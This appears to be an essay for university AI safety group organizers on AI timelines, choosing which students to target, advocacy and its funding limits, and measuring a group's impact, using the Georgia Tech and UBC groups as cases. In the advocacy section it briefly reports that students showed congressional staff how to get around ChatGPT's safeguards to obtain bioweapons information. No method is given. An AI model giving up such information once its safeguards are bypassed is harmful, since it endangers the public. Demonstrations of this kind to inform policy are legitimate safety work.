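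A student who started a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030. If the forecast is right, AI will probably overtake the best human researchers during that student's first or second year. The forecast also puts roughly even odds on AI being able to do all white-collar work by the start of 2028, halfway through the second year. A plan in which this student takes the course, finishes the degree, completes a research fellowship and gets a job in 2031 pays off only if the forecast is wrong or someone slows AI development.

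Both possibilities are likely enough that an organizer has to weigh them. Suppose, for illustration, that human safety researchers have a 50% chance of still being useful at the start of 2028 and a 15% chance in mid-2030. An hour spent on the first-year is then worth as much as an hour spent on a PhD student who could start in 2028 only if the first-year's eventual career would be more than three times as valuable. The Chicago organizer, who thinks short timelines are much less likely than most organizers do, would use a higher probability for 2030. That organizer also argues that student groups can achieve far more if AI takes longer to arrive, so they should plan for that case even if they think it is less likely.

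The calculation assumes that undergraduates wait until they graduate, and many of the best ones apparently don't. A reader who defended undergraduates in reply to the 2025 post gave no examples, but newer reports support that view. Chin and Rodskog write that top students fairly often go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6–12 months. Kairos once estimated that its most promising people would need one to three years to have an impact, so it considered moving away from early-career talent. It now estimates five to nine months, so it is expanding its support for university groups.

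Chin and Rodskog start student groups and Kairos funds them, so both have an interest in this being true. The estimates also describe a minority, since Kairos had in mind roughly the top 30% of people in its program for group organizers and the top 10% in SPAR. Kairos attributes the change mostly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led more people to take serious risks, such as dropping out of university.

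This complicates the case for undergraduates, because a first-year may be able to contribute in 2027 only by leaving university, as three Chicago students have done. A group whose theory of change depends on students leaving should write that down as an assumption, along with what it would tell a student who left for a career that didn't work out. For students who stay, the Chicago organizer thinks it makes sense to plan for a world at least five years away.

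The argument's deadline is roughly right on current forecasts, but degree level is a poor guide to who can meet it. Organizers would do better to ask each person what they could be doing in six months.

Organizers should also ask whether organizing is the best use of their own time. The 2025 post says the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organizers' own, and advises anyone doing impactful research not to give it up for more organizing. One former organizer commented that starting a club had taken time from building skills for direct work, and regretted much of it. By contrast, Yixiong Hao, the co-director at Georgia Tech, sees few ways to make a direct difference in the next three to five years and expects to do more good by convincing other people to work on the problem.

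### What happened when Georgia Tech changed direction

Georgia Tech's plan for 2025–26 applied much of this argument. Yixiong and Parv wrote that a good first-year needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry, while most graduate students only need to refocus their research. They planned to advertise less to undergraduates and rely on the group's reputation to attract them. Graduate students would get priority in existing programs, and perhaps their own workshops and hackathons.

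The group's numbers for its technical intro fellowship show how this went:

| | Autumn applicants | Autumn accepted | Spring applicants | Spring accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 67 | 18 | 50 | 38 |
| Master's students | 34 | 18 | 29 | 22 |
| PhD students | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-students | 29 | 13 | 3 | 2 |

In the autumn, the group accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants and about half of graduate applicants. In the spring, applications fell and the group accepted 76% of undergraduate applicants, who then made up more than half of the fellowship. A group can only favor graduate students if enough of them apply, and PhD applications had dropped from 20 to 6. Organizers at the 2024 workshop had warned that graduate students were hard to attract. A graduate reading group on empirical research drew about eight people a week and led to one research project.

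More than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs that year, which the group calls an outlier. It doesn't say how many were graduate students, so readers can't tell whether the new audience was responsible. The organizers themselves drew a lesson about talent search, which was to pick out a few highly motivated people and invest heavily in them. They also describe one-on-one meetings as probably the tool that groups neglect most.

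They also tried to recruit professors, which gergo thinks is usually a mistake. gergo agrees that a professor who switched to AI safety would be very valuable, but funding, publication venues, academic politics and years of commitment to another topic all discourage a switch. gergo makes exceptions for academics who already share the group's goals or work in a neighboring field, who could become mentors, and for new PhD students, who should just be shown an advertisement for the intro course. gergo is equally skeptical of trying to get AI safety into the official curriculum. Students can lose a lot of time on it, the content may get diluted, and people who take a course for credit have less reason to engage than people who give up their evenings.

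Georgia Tech's organizers met about eight new professors one-on-one. The meetings led to several research projects, a free room for coworking and the fellowship, and verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to an AI safety research center, with a go-ahead from the dean of computing. That is much more than gergo would predict, but verbal commitments are easy to make, and few universities have so much money for AI research. A sensible compromise would be to spend an afternoon listing the professors whose work is already close to AI safety and write only to them.

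### Advocacy as a fourth goal

Some groups also want to influence policy directly. In February 2025, students from Georgia Tech's group showed congressional staff how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards and obtain information about bioweapons. The group also answered two federal requests for information on AI policy. About twelve members wrote the responses in roughly three weeks, and the work brought in public policy students and faculty for the first time. For 2025–26, the organizers planned to brief politicians, local industry heads and community leaders because they expected AI to become a major issue for voters.

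Short timelines strengthen the case for political advocacy. Lifland and colleagues think the forecast makes it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, and a first-year student can write to a legislator this week. The main danger is to the field's reputation. The 2025 post on short timelines warns that AI safety could become a left-wing cause. Most campuses lean left, so successful student campaigning might make conservative politicians less willing to support regulation. The post recommends nonpartisan framing, starting with opinion pieces in university publications, and protesting only in unusual circumstances, such as after an AI-caused disaster.

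Funding rules are the more immediate obstacle. According to the same post, groups with Open Philanthropy grants could not engage in political or lobbying activities. Open Philanthropy has since handed most of these groups to Kairos, but the restriction remains. According to gergo, neither Kairos, Coefficient Giving nor the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund regards lobbying and advocacy as fieldbuilding, so groups can't spend their grants on either. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Nonlinear might pay for this work if the applicant states plainly what the money is for. Organizers who aren't sure whether a project, such as a reply to a government consultation, counts as lobbying or advocacy should ask their funder before they start.

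## How can a group tell whether its activities serve its goals?

Lucy and Josh wrote down four goals before their group's first year at UBC and later judged them too vague to measure. The last column below gives a possible way to make each goal measurable.

| Goal | Problem | A version the group could check |
|---|---|---|
| Get one to three students really excited about AI safety, as a core group | No agreed sign of excitement | By April, three students from outside the founding team have applied for a program or finished a project |
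| Have high-quality conversations every week | Organizers would be grading their own sessions | The group meets in 10 of 12 weeks, and most newcomers return within a month |
| Be visible enough for people who already care to find each other | No number | Five such people join without knowing an organizer |
| Within two years, have at least four people working on AI safety because of the group, and 15 taking it more seriously | "Because of" requires a record of earlier plans | Four people have paid safety jobs or placements that they weren't planning to seek when they joined |

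The year went much better than planned on most counts. About 50 people took part in programs, events averaged more than 30 attendees, and the leadership team grew from 4 to 12. Lucy and Josh now know of about seven former participants who work in AI safety, above the target of four. They guess the group helped lead at least some of them into the field.

Josh was disappointed anyway. The group was started partly in the hope that students think so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. Given so much interest, Josh had expected more members to pursue safety careers. The group had apparently hit its target, but the results gave little support to the theory behind it, so it makes sense to check the two separately.

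Attendance is the easiest thing to count, but it can mislead. The intro program had unusually high retention, and Lucy and Josh suspect this was because of the free dinners, which few UBC clubs offer. Their upskilling program, based on a machine learning engineering curriculum called ARENA, also had little dropout, but after seven weekly four-hour sessions, participants were only halfway through the first chapter. The facilitator believed that groups elsewhere, meeting for eight hours a week, typically got halfway through the second. What people volunteered for was more informative. Only one participant from the first term's intro program wanted to facilitate in the second term.

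### What the survey measured

The group's best evidence about careers is an anonymous survey from the first term. At the first and last sessions of the intro program, participants used a five-point scale, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, to rate the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI."

| | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|
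| Responses | 22 | 16 |
| Mean | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The mean rose by 0.28, about what would happen if four or five people in a group of 16 each moved up one point. But six fewer people answered the second time, and dropout alone could explain the whole rise. The first answers add up to 75 and the second to 59. If the 16 were all among the original 22 and none of them changed their answer, the missing six must have contributed 16 points, an average of about 2.7.

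The medians make this a little less likely. When an even number of people give whole-number answers, a median of 3.5 means that exactly half of them chose 4 or 5. So 11 of 22 agreed at the start and 8 of 16 at the end. If nobody changed their mind, three of the six missing respondents must have agreed, and nearly all of the other three must have strongly disagreed. That's possible, but a mixture of dropout and a few small shifts seems more likely. Either way, the share of respondents who intended to pursue such a career didn't rise.

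A group can improve on this for free. If each student writes their own made-up code on both forms, organizers can match the answers without knowing who gave them. Organizers should also contact people who left, since gergo finds that some dropouts are highly motivated. Someone also has to remember to repeat the survey, which Josh forgot to do in the second term.

The form could also ask people who don't intend to pursue a safety career for their main reason. Josh suggests that paid jobs may look out of reach, especially at a university with no interested faculty and no famous alumni in the field, that some students have family or money worries, and that others may not believe in the risk strongly enough to train for months without pay. More discussion might help the last group, but it wouldn't help students who already agree and can't see how to enter the field. The new organizers seem to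 think access is the main obstacle. They plan to list the skills that programs like SPAR expect, add a project to each course, and hold monthly dinners with people in Vancouver who work in AI safety.

### Would members have got there anyway?

Lucy once mentioned AI timelines to someone at a dance class who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. This person came to the group's events and later got into MATS and the Anthropic Fellowship. The group could reasonably count this as a success, though its counterfactual effect may have been small.

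BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* illustrates the difference between counting participants who enter the field and estimating how many entered because of the course. BlueDot offered places to 342 people in 2022, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it searched for them online, surveyed them, and counted 123 working in the field roughly full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had planned something else or nothing, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

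So the headline figure of 123 falls to about 20, or 6 for every 100 participants. This is BlueDot's judgment of its own course, and some of the 20 might have come across AI safety another way. But BlueDot says the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner, which also has some value. A student group can copy the method at almost no cost by asking applicants about their career plans, keeping the answers, and looking people up two years later.

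A stronger check would compare participants with similar people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programs, including Kairos and its Pathfinder program for student organizers. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters, an evaluator who is new to AI safety, suggests comparing applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it, because the difference between them is largely luck. UBC's group accepted 32 of its 58 first-term applicants, so it has 26 people it could look up. (Thomas-Walters recommends a checkbox on the application form asking for consent to this.)

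One commenter, who has worked on a similar program, objected that such programs exist mainly for their three or so best participants, whom this method leaves out. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make more difference to the marginal ones. Both could be right, and the question matters especially to a group that believes in talent search. Thomas-Walters adds that a placement benefits the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good, which organizers rarely consider.

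### Reading small numbers

Georgia Tech's group ran 16 intro fellowship cohorts of six to eight students in 2024–25, or roughly 100 to 130 fellows. Fewer than 20% of fellows become engaged members, but Yixiong and Parv estimate that more than 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members are past fellows. They describe the fellowship as having high recall and low precision, meaning it includes nearly everyone who will become engaged, along with many who won't.

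The 90% figure is the share of engaged members who took the fellowship, so it doesn't show how well the fellowship works. If a group had 20 engaged members and 18 of them took its fellowship, the figure would be 90% whether the fellowship had 100 students or 1,000. But the share of students who became engaged members would be 18% with 100 students and 1.8% with 1,000. If the group made everyone take the fellowship before joining anything else, the figure would be 100%, even if the course drove most students away. The 2023 career-influence survey has the same limitation.

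Conversion rates can also be misleading. About half of the people who submitted work to a hackathon track run by Georgia Tech's group went on to take the fellowship or become engaged members. This is much higher than the fellowship's 20%, but it includes people who only signed up for the fellowship. Someone who finishes a hackathon project has also already shown more commitment than someone who fills in a form.

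Careers are harder still to count, because there are so few of them. At gergo's rate of 1 to 5 per 100 course participants, which depends on how selective the course is, a group with 48 fellows a year can expect between 0.5 and 2.4 careers from each year's fellows. If every fellow has the same independent chance, the possible results look like this:

| Careers from one year's fellows | Chance at 1 per 100 | Chance at 5 per 100 |
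|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 9% |
| One | 30% | 22% |
| Two | 7% | 27% |
| Three or more | 1% | 43% |

A year that produces one career is therefore poor evidence about which kind of group it is, even though the second is five times as effective. A year with none is a bad sign, but a group in the middle of gergo's range, at 3 per 100, would have such a year about a quarter of the time. At 1 per 100, there is a 6% chance of six such years in a row, and the organizers who wrote the plan will have graduated by then. gergo also expects a small number of people to account for most of the impact, so even an accurate count of careers could be a poor measure of the group's impact.

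UBC's results look extraordinary by this standard. If all seven people now in the field were among the about 50 in the first year's programs, the rate would be 14 per 100. Some of the seven probably already planned to work in the field when they joined, as most of BlueDot's successes did.

The numbers are larger at earlier steps, such as attendance and applications, which have targets in the sample document. A group can use them to see quickly whether people are moving along the pipeline. But a group with 48 fellows a year will need other groups' data to tell whether the pipeline serves its goals.

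### Deciding in advance when to stop

Oxford's group ran a series of talks that took a lot of effort to organize, but most of its highly engaged members were just as happy to have the socials without a talk beforehand. The organizer who ran the group that year now thinks two or three talks would have been enough to give busy students who miss the first weeks of term another chance to join. The series continued partly because the group had already put so much work into it, and partly because nobody had said what would make them change the plan.

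A stopping rule would have helped. It gives a date, something to measure, a threshold, and what the group will do if the result falls short. Oxford's could have read:

> After the third talk, we will ask everyone in the reading groups how they found us. If fewer than three people mention a talk, we will replace the remaining talks with socials.

The threshold should depend on what else the organizers could do with the time. If a talk takes ten hours and brings in one new member, while ten hours of one-on-one meetings bring in two, the group should replace the talks with meetings, even if every seat is full.

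UBC's project sprints show why a rule also has to describe a fair test. The organizers first offered an optional project during reading break. A few participants expressed interest, but nobody did one. The organizers then held a sort of mini hackathon in the week before final exams, without mentors, and two people came. Lucy and Josh think they could instead have made a project compulsory and told participants so at the start.

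They may be right, since two badly timed events don't prove that UBC students dislike projects. But organizers can find an excuse for nearly any failure, so before the next attempt they could agree that a sprint in the middle of term, with a mentor and ready-made ideas, counts as a fair test. If fewer than a quarter of participants finish something under those conditions, the group should stop running projects and send interested students elsewhere.

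### Does writing a theory of change help?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of student groups with and without a written theory of change, and individual cases don't show whether having one helps. Stanford's group, for example, had a successful year while departing from much of its plan, which could mean that the plan was useful or that the organizers would have done fine without it. The closest evidence comes from companies and public bodies.

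*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies. The average correlation between formal planning and performance was 0.23, so differences in planning would account for only about 5% of the differences in performance. The correlation was weaker in studies that drew on more than one source of data, which suggests that part of it comes from managers describing both their planning and their results favorably in the same survey. One of the two tests for publication bias also found signs of it, so the true correlation may be lower.

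Student groups are small and often new, which makes the average even less informative about them. *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2023) analyzed 183 samples and found that larger firms benefited more from planning than smaller ones. It also found stronger effects in uncertain environments, and AI safety is certainly one. *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* (Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa, 2010) concluded that planning helps small firms, but that how much depends on how new the firm is, among other things. It recommends planning and learning at the same time.

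All of these studies have trouble separating the effect of a plan from the effect of being the kind of organization that writes one. In *Small Business Planning is Sticky*, for example, Mole and Goswami (2025) matched British firms that had an up-to-date plan with similar firms that didn't, and found that the planners had about 9.5% higher sales per employee. The advantage disappeared when they followed the same firms over several years. Having a plan made almost no difference for firms with one to nine employees, and the estimate for businesses with no employees was negative, though very imprecise.

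Random assignment avoids this problem. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomized trials in Milan, Turin and London with 759 firms, mostly young startups. All the founders attended the same number of classes and learned the same tools, including a one-page chart of their business model and ways of gathering evidence. Instructors taught only half of them to write a theory of why the business should work, draw testable predictions from it, and use the tools to check those predictions. One electronics seller theorized that customers wanted their problem solved and didn't care about technical details. To test this, the company advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and those cards sold much better than the rest.

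Founders with this training were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were also more likely to make exactly one major change of direction, and less likely to make more than two. Their firms earned about €7,000 more on average, but a few firms with very high revenue make this average uncertain, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four trials.

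Camuffo and colleagues count the extra abandoned projects as a benefit because dropping them frees time and money for better ideas, though nobody can know how those projects would have turned out. Founders also learn within weeks whether customers are buying, while a student group waits years for comparable evidence. The result is still encouraging for organizers who want to use a theory of change to decide what to drop. It offers much less support for writing one and never using it, since founders in the comparison group also filled in the business model chart.
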